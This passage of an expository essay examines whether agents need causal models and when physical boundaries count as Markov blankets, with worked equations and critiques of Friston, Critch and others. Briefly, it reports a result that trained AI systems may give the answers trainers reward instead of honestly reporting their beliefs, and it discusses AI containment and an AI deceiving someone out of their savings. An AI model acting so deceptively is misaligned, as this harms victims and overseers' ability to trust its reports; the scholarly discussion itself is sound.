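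Such a table would soon become impractical. With ten variables that have two values each, someone could leave each variable alone, fix it at either value or reverse it. That makes 4¹⁰ combinations, or more than a million, not counting mixtures. If each variable had at most two direct causes, a causal model would need at most 40 probabilities. An agent with limited memory has a strong reason to store something like the model itself, though the theorems don't include this argument about memory.

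Even an agent that stores a causal model might not reveal it. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider AI systems that choose optimally under every shift, and so meet the conditions of Richens and Everitt's theorem. They prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee that such a system will honestly report its beliefs about things its trainers can't observe. The system might instead learn to give the answers its trainers would mark as correct.

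The 2025 theorem more strongly challenges the view that agents don't need models. Richens and colleagues contrast it with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal representations. If the theorem's conditions hold, the agent's policy must contain accurate information about what its actions do. But the proof requires an agent to succeed at a large family of goals, whereas Watt's governor and Beer's simulated agent each had one task. For the small environment in the experiment, testing every transition at depth 50 would take on the order of 100,000 goals.

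The need for causal knowledge is clearer when a change reverses the effect of a response. If someone replaces a heater with an air conditioner, the thermostat will respond to the cold by making the room colder. An agent that knew about the replacement and understood what both machines do could reverse its response immediately. Ashby's homeostat could also recover from a reversed connection, but it did so by trying random settings after its variables had gone out of bounds.

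The settings that a homeostat finds in many altered environments might together contain enough information to recover the causes at work in them. But the homeostat has only one of those settings at a time, and it finds each new one by trial and error. A regulator can therefore do without a causal model if it can survive its errors while it searches. It needs causal knowledge in advance when the first wrong response could be fatal and neither evolution nor a designer has already provided a response it can rely on.

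## When is a boundary a Markov blanket?

The fifth step of the argument treats an agent's boundary as a Markov blanket. Pearl defined Markov blankets for variables in a graph that someone has drawn, and Friston used the idea to make a claim about physical things such as cells. A cell's membrane physically separates the inside from the outside, but that alone doesn't make it a blanket in Friston's sense.

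Friston (2019), in *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, describes a whole system, such as a cell and the water around it, by an equation for how its state x changes:

dx/dt = f(x) + ω

Here f(x) is the average rate of change from state x, and ω represents random fluctuations. He assumes that the fraction of time the system spends in each state eventually settles to a fixed distribution p(x), the steady state. A cell at steady state still takes in food, gives off heat and passes through many states, but some of them occur far more often than others.

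Friston divides the variables into four groups:

| States | Example in a cell | What acts on them directly |
|---|---|---|
| External (η) | chemicals in the water | η, s, a |
| Sensory (s) | receptors on the surface | η, s, a |
| Active (a) | pumps in the membrane | s, a, μ |
| Internal (μ) | molecules inside | s, a, μ |

The sensory and active states together form the blanket, b. The outside affects the inside only through b, and the inside affects the outside only through b. Friston also requires that, at steady state,

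p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b).

Someone who knew the exact state of the cell's surface at a given moment could then learn nothing more about the water by looking inside the cell.

Friston expects to find the same pattern of Markov blankets at every scale. In one illustration, he zooms in from a planet to a city of commuters, then to a brain, a nerve cell and its organelles, with a new set of blankets at each level.

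Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, explain that the theory assumes both the steady state and the blanket as part of its definition of a system. It then describes how any such system must behave. A cell eventually divides or dies, so the steady state is an idealisation, though it may be a reasonable one over a shorter period. It is harder to judge whether a cell has a blanket, because we can't see conditional independence by looking at a membrane.

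### Contact is not the same as information

The table above describes which variables act directly on which, while the equation describes what we can infer about one variable from the values of others. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) pointed out in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* that Friston's earlier work defined the blanket by direct influence and his later work by the steady state. They proved that neither definition implies the other.

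For example, suppose a nutrient passes through a membrane. Let η be its concentration outside the cell, b its concentration in the membrane and μ its concentration inside, each measured as a departure from its average. η and μ never affect each other directly. Each variable also gets independent noise, √2 dW, which alone would add 2 to its variance per unit of time.

First, let the coupling through b be symmetric, so that each variable affects its neighbour exactly as much as the neighbour affects it:

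dη = (b/2 − η) dt + √2 dW₁
db = (η/2 + μ/2 − b) dt + √2 dW₂
dμ = (b/2 − μ) dt + √2 dW₃

At steady state, the variances and covariances no longer change. By symmetry, Cov(η,b) and Cov(b,μ) are equal, and we can call them both C. Setting the rates of change to zero gives four equations:

- −2 Var(η) + C + 2 = 0
- −2 Var(b) + 2C + 2 = 0
- −2 Cov(η,μ) + C = 0
- −2C + ½[Var(η) + Var(b) + Cov(η,μ)] = 0

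The solution is C = 1, Var(η) = 3/2, Var(b) = 2 and Cov(η,μ) = 1/2. The steady state of a linear system like this one is Gaussian, and in that case, as *Identifiability from Stationary Covariance in Linear SDEs with Reciprocal Interactions* (2026) also notes, two variables are independent given a third exactly when their conditional covariance is zero. Here it is

Cov(η,μ | b) = Cov(η,μ) − Cov(η,b) Cov(b,μ) / Var(b) = 1/2 − (1 × 1)/2 = 0.

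So b is a Markov blanket. Now let the nutrient flow only inwards, in a one-way chain:

dη = −η dt + √2 dW₁
db = (η − b) dt + √2 dW₂
dμ = (b − μ) dt + √2 dW₃

We can find the steady state one quantity at a time:

1. −2 Var(η) + 2 = 0, so Var(η) = 1.
2. Var(η) − 2 Cov(η,b) = 0, so Cov(η,b) = 1/2.
3. 2 Cov(η,b) − 2 Var(b) + 2 = 0, so Var(b) = 3/2.
4. Cov(η,b) − 2 Cov(η,μ) = 0, so Cov(η,μ) = 1/4.
5. Cov(η,μ) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(b,μ) = 0, so Cov(b,μ) = 7/8.

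The conditional covariance is therefore

Cov(η,μ | b) = 1/4 − (1/2 × 7/8)/(3/2) = 1/4 − 7/24 = −1/24.

This isn't zero, so b is not a blanket, even though η can affect μ only through b.

The reason is that μ depends on past values of b as well as the present one. Suppose we know b now and find that μ is unusually high. Then b was probably higher a moment ago and has since fallen. A fall in b suggests that η is low, which is why the covariance is negative.

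If we knew the whole history of b, this inference would add nothing. The value of μ depends only on that history and on the noise W₃, which never affects η or b. Once we know the history, only W₃ leaves μ uncertain, so μ is independent of η.

In one of Pearl's graphs without loops, an arrow from η to b and another from b to μ would make b a blanket. The standard way to represent feedback is to draw each variable once for each moment, which gives a much larger graph. The rule fails there because the present value of b doesn't block the route from the past of η to the present of μ, which goes through b's earlier values.

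Biehl and colleagues' result also works in the other direction. Suppose that η and μ affect each other directly and with opposite signs:

dη = (μ − η) dt + √2 dW₁
dμ = (−η − μ) dt + √2 dW₂

Both variances are 1, and the two effects on the covariance cancel, so it is 0. At any given moment, η and μ are independent, even though they constantly interact with nothing between them. An observer who looked for boundaries only in the steady state would wrongly conclude that a boundary separates them. Kennaway makes a similar point about control systems, where strong causal links can leave no correlation.

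### What the wiring guarantees

The symmetric system has a blanket because of the particular strengths of its couplings. We might hope that a more elaborate pattern of connections would guarantee a blanket regardless of their strengths.

*Conditional Independence in Stationary Diffusions* (Boege, Drton and colleagues, 2024) proves that this hope nearly always fails. It studies systems in which each variable has its own independent noise, and identifies which conditional independences hold at steady state however strongly the variables affect one another. It links two variables if some variable affects both, directly or through others, counting each variable as affecting itself. If every variable belongs to the inside, the outside or the blanket, the theorem guarantees a blanket only when no series of these links connects the inside to the outside.

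In the chain, η affects both b and μ, so links connect all three variables. The same is true whenever the outside can affect the inside through the boundary. The pattern of links alone can therefore guarantee a blanket only for a cell that does not interact with its surroundings. Other systems have a blanket only if their links happen to have the right strengths, as in the symmetric example.

One way to get the strengths right is to remove what Friston calls solenoidal flow, a steady circulation through equally probable states. In the one-way chain, η tends to rise first, then b, then μ, and they fall in the same order. A film of this chain would look wrong played backwards, while a film of the symmetric example would look the same in both directions. Physicists say that a system like the symmetric example is in equilibrium. With equal, independent noise, a system in equilibrium always has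 the blanket that its pattern of contacts suggests, but a living cell is never in equilibrium.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr centred their answer to Biehl and colleagues on this circulation. In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), they accepted some of the criticisms but denied that any refuted the principle.

An agent's own activity seems likely to produce the troublesome kind of circulation. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) studied weakly coupled linear systems. They found that the circulation linking active and external states is, to a first approximation, proportional to the direct effect of active states on external ones, because Friston's division allows that effect but doesn't allow external states to affect active ones directly. Removing all circulation between the four groups left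 only symmetric interactions between them. They doubted that living things, which treat inside and outside very differently, could meet this requirement.

Biehl and colleagues found a related problem with one set of assumptions that Friston had used to rule out the circulation. Combined with his division of the variables, those assumptions stop sensory states from directly affecting internal ones, and active states from directly affecting external ones. The four groups then form a line from external to sensory to active to internal states. It is hard to see why states should be called "sensory" if the internal states can't respond to them directly.

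### Tests in two systems out of equilibrium

The examples so far are linear, and Friston's defenders replied that living systems are not. Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022), in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, therefore tested two standard nonlinear models. In both, the inside, x, and the outside, y, interact only through boundary variables, b. They measured the conditional mutual information I(x;y|b), the number of bits of information that knowing x provides about y when b is already known. It is zero if b is a Markov blanket and positive otherwise.

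Their first model was a pair of Lorenz systems, each a set of three equations with chaotic solutions. One variable from each system belonged to the blanket, and the systems affected each other only through these two variables. The researchers ran 10 million simulations from random starting points and found that the conditional mutual information was clearly above zero. When they disconnected the systems, it fell to nearly zero, and they attributed the remainder to sampling noise.

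The estimate is probably rough, because dividing each of the six variables into 25 ranges gives about 244 million possible combinations, far more than the number of simulations. The disconnected pair is a useful check on this, though the sampling error may differ between the two cases.

Friston and several colleagues had earlier found a blanket in the same model, but they had approximated the model's steady state by a Gaussian distribution, which can hide dependence between variables. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and y = x², then the covariance of x and y is 0 even though x determines y. Aguilera and colleagues note that the earlier paper claimed a blanket only for the approximation.

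The second model was an Ising model with six units, each in one of two states, +1 or −1. At each step, one unit updates, and its new state depends on the states of the units connected to it. The system has only 64 states, so the researchers could calculate its probabilities exactly.

When all the couplings were equal, the system was in equilibrium and the conditional mutual information was exactly zero. The researchers then drew 10,000 random sets of couplings, in which one unit could affect another more than the other affected it. They also measured entropy production, which reflects how easily one could tell a recording of the system from the same recording played backwards. The conditional mutual information rose with entropy production, especially near the point where the model changes from disorder to order.

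This is fairly good evidence that contact boundaries are often not exact blankets out of equilibrium, at least in small systems. Aguilera and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show what happens in large ones.

### Weak blankets and large systems

An inexact blanket may still be a useful approximation. In the one-way chain, once b is known, μ provides only about 0.001 bits of information about η. If we multiply both couplings by c, the conditional covariance becomes −c⁴/(16 + 8c²). Halving the couplings changes it from −1/24 to −1/288.

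Other arrangements leak more. Suppose b varies by itself and drives both η and μ:

db = −b dt + √2 dW₁
dη = (b − η) dt + √2 dW₂
dμ = (b − μ) dt + √2 dW₃

The conditional covariance is now 1/4, because both variables depend on the same past values of b. If we already know b, learning μ gives us about 0.03 more bits of information about η. Aguilera and colleagues calculate that this pattern is the main source of dependence in linear systems with weak couplings. In their approximation, the blanket holds when we ignore products of couplings, but fails when we include products of two couplings, unless the terms cancel.

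Defenders of the principle argue that the dependence disappears in large systems. *On Bayesian mechanics* describes a "sparse coupling conjecture" that every sufficiently large random system with few direct connections has a blanket. It cites a proof that this holds with probability one for many such systems. It accepts that blankets are rare in small linear systems but calls such systems a poor guide to most physical things.

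Heins and Da Costa worked out when a lack of direct contact leads to a blanket in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022). Their equations imply that a linear system with Friston's pattern of contacts has an exact blanket if no circulation links the outer pair of groups (η and s) with the inner pair (a and μ), even if there is circulation within each pair. This condition is less restrictive than the assumptions Biehl and colleagues criticised, and it still allows the senses to affect the interior directly.

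The argument for large systems is probabilistic. Whether an external variable is independent of an internal one depends on a sum of products. Each term multiplies the circulation between the external variable and a third variable by the statistical link between that third variable and the internal one. If most of the circulations and most of the links are zero, a non-zero circulation will rarely be paired with a non-zero link.

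For example, suppose each list has three non-zero entries in random places. The probability that none of them coincide is 0.29 if the lists have 10 entries, 0.91 if they have 100, and 0.99 if they have 1,000.

This makes weak blankets plausible, but the calculation concerns only one pair of variables, and a blanket requires every external variable to be independent of every internal one. With 500 variables on each side there are 250,000 pairs, so even if 99 per cent of them are independent, 2,500 are not. These failures would probably cluster around the membrane, where the inside and outside are closest.

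The argument also comes close to assuming its conclusion, because it starts from sparse statistical links, and a missing link is itself a conditional independence. Heins and Da Costa say that whether this assumption is fair depends on what real systems are like. They think it is most likely to hold where parts interact only with their neighbours in space. For nonlinear systems, they add the condition that the circulation between two variables doesn't depend on a third, and they leave checking this in realistic models to future work. Heins also helped run the Lorenz and Ising tests, so he has contributed to both sides of the dispute.

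Adding internal variables can make a boundary leak more. Suppose that, in the last example, b drives many internal molecules instead of one, each with its own noise. Their average records b's past much more clearly than any single molecule does, so together they provide about 0.16 bits about η, compared with 0.03 bits from one molecule. A membrane's voltage might act like b, since it affects many things inside a cell at once.

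### Blankets made of histories

Another reply changes the definition. Some later versions of the theory require independence given the blanket's path, meaning its whole history over some period, rather than given its present state. The one-way chain satisfies the new definition.

The choice of definition affects which systems have blankets. The following table compares the three systems that have a variable b between η and μ:

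| System | Covariance given b now | Covariance given b's whole history |
|---|---|---|
| symmetric coupling | 0 | −0.05 |
| one-way chain | −0.04 | 0 |
| b drives both | 0.25 | 0 |

In the symmetric system, b is a blanket at each moment, but its history is not, because b's movements are a common effect of η and μ. Knowing that history reduces the variance of η + μ from 2 to about 1.80 but leaves the variance of η − μ at 2. The covariance of η and μ given b's history is therefore (1.80 − 2)/4, or −0.05. For the same reason, a cow's heat loss and heat production become informative about each other once someone knows its blood temperature.

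Friston's division of the blanket into sensory and active states solves this problem. Internal states don't directly affect sensory states, and external states don't directly affect active states, so no blanket variable is directly affected by both sides. The internal and external states are then independent given the full histories of s and a, provided that each group of states has its own noise and that the internal and external states were independent at the start. Unlike the steady-state blanket, this one follows from which states directly affect which, regardless of how strong those effects are.

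A blanket of this kind also fits better with the earlier steps of the argument, because regulators often need a memory. Suppose Ann has seen seven heads in ten flips of her coin, and then closes her eyes and sits still. Someone who knew only the present state of her senses and muscles would give the next flip a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. Someone who could also read her memory would say 67 per cent. Her memory contains information about the coin that her present boundary doesn't, so her present boundary isn't a blanket. But her memory adds no information about the coin for someone who already knows everything she has seen.

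This conflict doesn't arise for every regulator with a memory. An integral controller stores information about a disturbance, but its correction at each moment reveals what it has stored. The conflict arises when an agent keeps information for later use, the case Wentworth's memory theorem covers. If a regulator must store a model that doesn't show in its present behaviour, step three of the argument is hard to combine with a blanket defined by the present state.

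A drawback of the path definition is that the blanket is no longer a physical surface we could point to, because a membrane at a given moment doesn't contain its complete history. The recent past may be enough in practice, since the effect of b on μ in the one-way chain fades by about 63 per cent per unit of time. But for an animal that remembers its childhood, the relevant history could be as long as its life.

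The 2025 review *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* still uses the older definition, in which internal and external states are independent given the blanket's state, and derives the behaviour of the most likely internal states from it. The claim that internal states infer external ones originally relied on this definition, so defending path-based blankets doesn't automatically defend that claim.

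### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

Even if a system meets the mathematical condition exactly, its blanket may not be a real boundary. In the graph of the cow in the wind, for example, the blanket of heat production included the wind, so it wasn't the surface of anything. With different variables in the graph, we would have found a different blanket.

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues use "Pearl blanket" for a set of variables like this one, which belongs to a scientist's model. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a boundary in the world, such as the one between an organism and its environment. They compare the two to a map and its territory, and argue that writers on the free energy principle often conflate the two. Other writers have used blankets to settle where a mind ends, what counts as alive, and whether the Earth's climate system resembles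 an organism.

Bruineberg and colleagues connect the two kinds of blanket with two research programmes. In "inference with a model", scientists use a graph to describe a system, or an animal's brain uses a model to work out what is happening around it. The blankets are features of those models. In "inference within a model", the physical system itself is the model, and the blanket is literally its edge. The first programme has a good scientific record, but Bruineberg and colleagues deny that this record supports the second.

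Critics argue that defenders of Markov blankets face a dilemma. If a blanket is only a statistical tool, we can't use it to determine where an organism or a mind ends. If it is a real boundary, we need further premises about which variables to use and why independence between them should mark the edge of a thing. The philosophical case for the boundary would then depend mostly on those premises.

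In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) accept the distinction but think it is one of degree. A biologist could start by using a blanket as a convenient summary of some data, then add to the model how the membrane produces itself or how the organism moves and senses. The more specific the model's claims about causes, the more reasonable it is to say that its blanket describes something real. In their view, the blanket also contributes to the explanation by specifying which parts of the model concern the boundary. They reject the literal reading that blankets exist in nature, because adding detail to a model doesn't stop it from being a model.

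This is a sensible description of how science often proceeds, but it leaves much of the dilemma unresolved. When a biologist discovers how a membrane rebuilds itself, that discovery is the reason to believe in the boundary. The conditional independence may be a consequence of the boundary, or it may be absent, as in the one-way chain. It can also be present without a boundary, as when η and μ push each other in opposite directions. Seth and colleagues themselves say a better model should take into account the limited evidence that blankets exist out of equilibrium.

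A defender might reply that every scientific theory needs auxiliary assumptions, and that a general theory of agents needn't give each agent a single boundary. Both points seem right. A hermit crab has one boundary at its skin and another at its shell. We would probably choose the skin to explain how the crab controls the salt in its blood, and the shell to explain how it survives an attack by a fish. But then we are choosing the boundary to suit our question, and we can use the blanket condition at most to test whether the boundary we chose screens off the inside from the outside.

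## How can a boundary be tracked when it moves, leaks and is rebuilt?

A hermit crab walks, eats, and swaps its shell for a larger one as it grows, so its boundary moves and the boundary's material changes. A Markov blanket, by contrast, is usually a fixed set of variables.

Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, argued in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023) that no fixed set of variables can follow an agent, an argument he credits to Sam Eisenstat. It assumes a causal graph in which each variable describes one place at one time. We can draw a Markov blanket around something that stays still, or that moves in a known direction at a known speed, because we know in advance which places it will occupy. But an agent's path depends on what it senses, so we can't pick out those places in advance.

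Suppose a crab on a long, narrow beach moves one metre left or right each minute, depending on where it smells food. After ten minutes it could be in any of 11 places. No set of variables is certain to contain the crab and nothing else, because a set that covers one place will often miss the crab, and a set that covers all 11 will include ten places that contain only sand.

Finding out where the crab went doesn't help us identify the blanket, because a blanket depends on the probabilities before anyone learns the variables' values. Once we know every value, no variable provides new information about another, so any set is trivially a blanket.

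We could instead draw a graph with one variable for the crab at each moment, wherever it is. Demski accepted that this would work. But someone who can draw that graph already knows which parts of the world are the crab, so they don't need a blanket to find it.

### A blanket that follows the agent

Wentworth replied that Demski had considered only "structural" blankets, which cut a graph in two. In general, any random variable can be a blanket if the inside is independent of the outside once we know that variable. The temperature at the crab's shell is a single variable, even though its value comes from different places as the crab moves.

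For example, suppose there are two rock pools, each equally likely to be warm or cold, and the crab is equally likely to be in either. Its metabolism is fast with probability 0.8 if the water at its shell is warm and 0.2 if it is cold. If we know only that the left pool is warm, the probability of a fast metabolism is 0.65. If we then learn the right pool's temperature, the probability rises to 0.8 if that pool is warm or falls to 0.5 if it is cold, so the left pool's temperature isn't a blanket. If we know that the water at the crab's shell is warm, the probability is 0.8, and learning either pool's temperature or the crab's position doesn't change it.

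Wentworth also suggested that Demski might defend himself by arguing that if we don't know where the agent is, we presumably don't know which variable is the blanket. Demski rejected this defence. We can know that the temperature at the shell screens off the crab without knowing which pool the crab is in.

Demski seems right about this, but Wentworth's worry applies to a different task, which is calculating the temperature at the shell from a complete physical description of the beach. This requires a rule that picks out the crab in any arrangement of matter. The blanket condition can test such a rule but doesn't provide one.

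Demski later noted on his post that its argument had unnecessarily assumed that blankets must fit neatly into a causal model. He still saw a drawback to dropping that assumption, because a blanket made of arbitrary variables needn't have inputs and outputs, and a theory of agents probably needs both.

One commenter proposed recovering the inputs with a high-level causal model whose interventions match interventions on the physical world. In such a model, warming the water at the crab's shell would mean warming whichever pool the crab is in. This would make the temperature an input again, but it would still require a way to find the crab.

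### Critch's directed boundaries

Critch's definition in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* describes a living system in five steps:

1. The world has a complete state W at each moment, and its next state depends only on its present one.
2. W divides into the viscera V, the boundary and the environment E. These needn't be fixed regions of space, because each is a function of the whole state.
3. The boundary divides into an active part A, which the viscera mainly control, and a passive part P, which the environment mainly controls.
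4. To a good approximation, E doesn't directly affect V or A, and V doesn't directly affect P or E.
5. The viscera and boundary together make decisions that keep all of this true.

Critch measures how far the fourth step fails by the information that bypasses the boundary. With a prime for the value at the next moment, the two leaks are

infiltration = I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = I(P′, E′; V | A, P, E).

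Infiltration is the extra information the environment provides about what the system will do next when the system's present state is already known. Exfiltration is the corresponding quantity in the outward direction. Each is then summarized by its average or maximum over time.

Suppose a molecule inside a cell has two equally likely states and normally stays in the same one. Half the time there is radiation, which the cell's receptors don't detect. The radiation leaves the molecule equally likely to end up in either state. Someone who doesn't know whether there is radiation gives the molecule a 25 per cent chance of changing, which is 0.81 bits of uncertainty. Someone who does know has 1 bit of uncertainty half the time and none otherwise, an average of 0.5 bits. The infiltration is the difference, 0.31 bits.

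Ordinary sensing isn't a leak. If a receptor detects a nutrient and a molecule inside the cell responds only to the receptor, the infiltration is 0. An example of exfiltration is a scanner reading someone's intention from their brain before they speak or move.

These measures also avoid the conflict between memory and steady-state blankets. Ann's memory of her ten coin flips is part of V, which both measures take into account. Given what she already remembers, the coin no longer affects her, and given the coin's bias, her memory doesn't affect the next flip.

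*Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (2025) also treats separation as a matter of degree. It assigns each point in space a density from 0 to 1, which measures how close the inside and outside are to being independent, given a local blanket. At a density of 1 they are fully independent, and the paper's version of inference is undefined because no information crosses. Critch's system, by contrast, can perceive without any leak, because he counts only information that bypasses the senses as a leak.

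The size of a leak depends on the surroundings. If radiation is present only 1 per cent of the time, the infiltration in our example falls to about 0.04 bits. With no radiation it is 0, even though the membrane is the same. A low figure may therefore mean only that nothing has tested the boundary. We would learn more by intervening to expose the cell to radiation.

A measure based on information can also miss a physical leak. If we gave the cell a receptor that always registered the radiation but changed nothing else, the measured infiltration would fall to 0, because we could infer E completely from P. The radiation would still pass through the membrane and disturb the molecule.

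### Decisions that keep the system going

For the last step, Critch defines a decision rule as a function that takes V, A and P and gives probabilities for V′ and A′. E is not an input, so the rule can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is 0. Over a longer period, a rule fits well only if the boundary stays mostly intact and the system's own actions don't make the rule false.

For example, one rule might describe how a cow grazes, walks and shelters. If the cow walks off a cliff, the rule may predict the last step correctly, but it soon stops working because scavengers and the weather determine what happens to the body. In this sense, a system lives on as long as a decision rule still describes it. The measure is how predictable the system is from the inside, not how clever its decisions are.

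The environment has its own rule, which predicts E′ and P′ from A, P and E. This rule must also keep working for the system to survive. Critch suggests that this condition could define a niche, an environment hospitable enough for the system to last.

Unlike a plain blanket, Critch's boundary has a direction, a degree of leakage and a connection with survival. The connection with survival is loose, because almost any function can be a decision rule, so a stone seems to qualify with the rule "stay as you are". Critch says he is defining living systems, many of which aren't very agentic, but the definition would need a further condition to exclude the stone.

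In a comment, Scott Garrabrant, another researcher in agent foundations, doubted that every feature of a boundary is either active or passive. For example, the pressure on a crab's claw as it grips a rock depends on both the crab and the rock. Critch proposed assigning each feature to whichever side controls it more, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit between contributors. This gives a definite answer, but a feature that the two sides control almost equally doesn't fit naturally into either category.

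Critch had written most of his definition before he noticed its similarity to Friston's four-way division. He disagrees with Friston's followers about what living systems do. He thinks many organisms settle for what is good enough rather than minimising anything, and that organisms exist because they tend to preserve their functioning as decision-makers, rather than because they minimise surprise.

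### Respecting another agent's boundary

Critch wants the definition because he thinks a better account of boundaries would help with eight problems in AI safety, including keeping an AI contained, getting it to accept correction and limiting its side effects. Containment is the most direct case, since a contained AI should affect the world only through approved outputs. In Critch's terms, it should have almost no exfiltration.

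He also wants AI to respect the boundaries of people and of humanity as a whole. Most human preferences are hard to specify, but very different agents could share the concepts of information and causation. He therefore suggests, in what he labels speculation, that respect for boundaries tends to emerge as a standard for getting along. According to *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, Demski also wanted a mathematical definition of trying not to violate another agent's boundary, and saw no fundamental reason why there couldn't be one.

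An agent can cross another's boundary and still respect it. Critch describes two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Bailey's own decision rule leads it to open up, Alex crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. The same is true of a surgeon who operates with a patient's consent.

But an agent can do harm without any infiltration. If an AI sends someone false messages to persuade them to hand over their savings, its influence reaches the victim only through the eyes, which are part of P. The victim's decision rule also still works, since persuasion is one of the things it predicts. A comment on *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* raises the related concern that a hostile superintelligence might act through people it had influenced. The commenter wanted a way to map who influences whom, which neither leak measure provides.

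### Finding boundaries in data

We can use these definitions to test a proposed boundary, but we still have to find one to test. There are about 3.5 billion ways to label 20 particles as inside, outside or boundary, and many more if the labels can change over time. Most of the labelings that form blankets don't correspond to anything we would call an object.

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, narrow the search by looking for the labels that give the simplest description of the whole system. Their blankets are of the path-based kind, in which inside and outside are independent given the boundary's history. The input is a series of measurements of many small elements, such as the temperature at each point on a fuse. The algorithm assumes that a few hidden variables summarise the environment, a few the boundary and a few the interior.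 It works as follows:

1. Each element has a label at each moment, and its measurements depend only on the hidden variables for that label.
2. The environment's variables and the interior's variables affect each other only through the boundary's.
3. An element's label can change, but an element can't go straight from inside to outside. It has to spend time in the boundary.
4. The algorithm estimates the probability of each label from the current estimate of the hidden variables, then re-estimates the hidden variables from the labels, and repeats this until the results settle. It then updates its estimates of how the variables and labels change.

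Elements hold their labels only temporarily, so a boundary can be tracked as a flame moves along a fuse or an organism replaces its material. Beck and Ramstead ran the algorithm at least ten times on each of four simulated systems and kept the run with the best score for each. The score rewards fit to the data and penalises complexity.

| System | Most common or best result |
|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, five hanging balls that pass on momentum | the moving balls are the object, the still balls the environment, and balls in the middle of a collision the boundary |
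| burning fuse | the flame is the object, with a boundary at its front and back |
| Lorenz attractor, a point that moves chaotically between two regions | the point is "object" in one region, "environment" in the other and "boundary" in between |
| particles that form a cell-like cluster | five objects, including an early membrane, a later membrane and two forms of nucleus |

The best demonstration is a flame moving along a fuse. Critics had cited flames as things that persist without a Markov blanket, and Friston had written that a candle flame couldn't have one. Beck and Ramstead trained the algorithm on 200 simulated flames. Its labels followed the flame along the fuse, and when one flame went out, the algorithm no longer identified an object. An earlier method with fixed labels had picked out the middle ball of Newton's cradle however the balls moved.

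The algorithm doesn't always give sensible answers. In some runs on the fuse, it labelled the burnt part as the object, though these runs had lower scores. In its most common solution for the cradle, no ball belongs to the boundary most of the time. In the second most common, the still balls form the boundary between a ball on the left and a ball on the right. The variables for the flame's interior tracked its heat but hardly tracked its position, which the environment's variables tracked better.

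The algorithm divided the cell-like cluster, which is closer to an organism, although we would probably count it as one thing. When the membrane grew rotating arms, the algorithm gave it a new label, as if another object had replaced it. It also kept reassigning eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane from one object to another. The algorithm therefore tracked changes in behaviour better than a continuing individual.

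Beck and Ramstead claim that their demonstrations settle the dispute over whether things like flames have Markov blankets. The results show that moving blankets can describe flames usefully, but the algorithm assumes a blanket structure, so it will produce a blanket whatever the data. The Lorenz attractor illustrates the problem, because its state at any moment is a single point, with no inside to separate from an outside. They partly allow for this when they say that a blanket marks only a possible division of a system, and that good labels are useful for prediction rather than metaphysically special.

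The present version of their algorithm isn't reliable for prediction either. It treats the hidden dynamics as linear, so it counts any departure from linearity as noise. Without new data, its labels become uniformly uncertain. It also finds objects rather than agents, and it handles a flame, which doesn't regulate itself, better than the cell.

### Looking for agents without labels

Gunnar Zarncke's method is meant to find agents specifically. It starts with unlabelled records of many variables and discards the variables that hardly change. It then groups variables that share a lot of information and tests whether each group has a blanket, allowing a small leak ε. If the test fails, it repeats the grouping with fewer, larger groups. Finally, it classifies the variables in each group as sensory, active or internal.

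Zarncke tested the method on simulated controllers in a shared environment. When the controllers interacted or shared resources, the method quickly merged them into one agent. With a strict tolerance ε, two cows that respond to each other count as one agent, but a loose tolerance would allow boundaries where none exist.

It also merged agents that behaved identically. Separate solar panels that respond to sunlight in the same way come out as a single agent, because the grouping step puts them together and the blanket test then accepts the group. But separate boundaries would also pass the test, because once we know how bright the sun is, observing one panel gives us no more information about another.

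The method also tended to misclassify variables that rarely changed, so Zarncke redesigned the simulated controllers to avoid rare changes. Real agents have many such variables, including some that matter only in emergencies. An overlooked common cause can put a boundary in the wrong place, and an agent that changes its behaviour during the recording is hard to classify. The method doesn't yet find agents in real-world data, and these difficulties would probably be worse for AI systems spread over many computers.

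Experiments might help with some of this. If we shade one solar panel and only that panel responds, we have evidence that there are several panels. We couldn't get that evidence just by recording identical panels.

*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2017) identifies an entity without using a blanket, as a pattern across space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. For example, a crab in one place now makes a crab nearby a minute later more likely. The pattern can include different places at different times, so it isn't confined to a fixed set of variables.

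### Boundaries that rebuild themselves

All these methods treat change as an obstacle to finding a boundary. In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, Clark argues that an organism survives partly by changing its boundaries. A caterpillar crawls and eats leaves, while the butterfly it becomes flies and drinks nectar. The caterpillar's organisation ends, but the animal hasn't failed to maintain itself. The change may help the species, because young and adults can live in the same area without competing for food.

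By Clark's figures, insects that undergo metamorphosis make up at least 40 per cent of all animals, so he doesn't think this is a rare exception. Like Nave, he treats an organism as a process, and he identifies the agent with the whole life cycle, which builds and rebuilds its own boundaries. Genes control the sequence of stages, and blocking certain genes prevents a caterpillar from becoming a pupa.

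Clark extends the argument to people. A blind person's cane becomes part of the boundary at which they gather evidence, and stops being part of it when they lose the cane. A spider's web and a person's notebook can also belong to a larger system that keeps itself going. Hohwy places the mind's boundary at the nervous system's inputs and outputs, and worried that extended boundaries would multiply the agents in one body. Clark replies that a persisting agent never had a single fixed boundary, and that which boundary we emphasise depends on what we want to explain.

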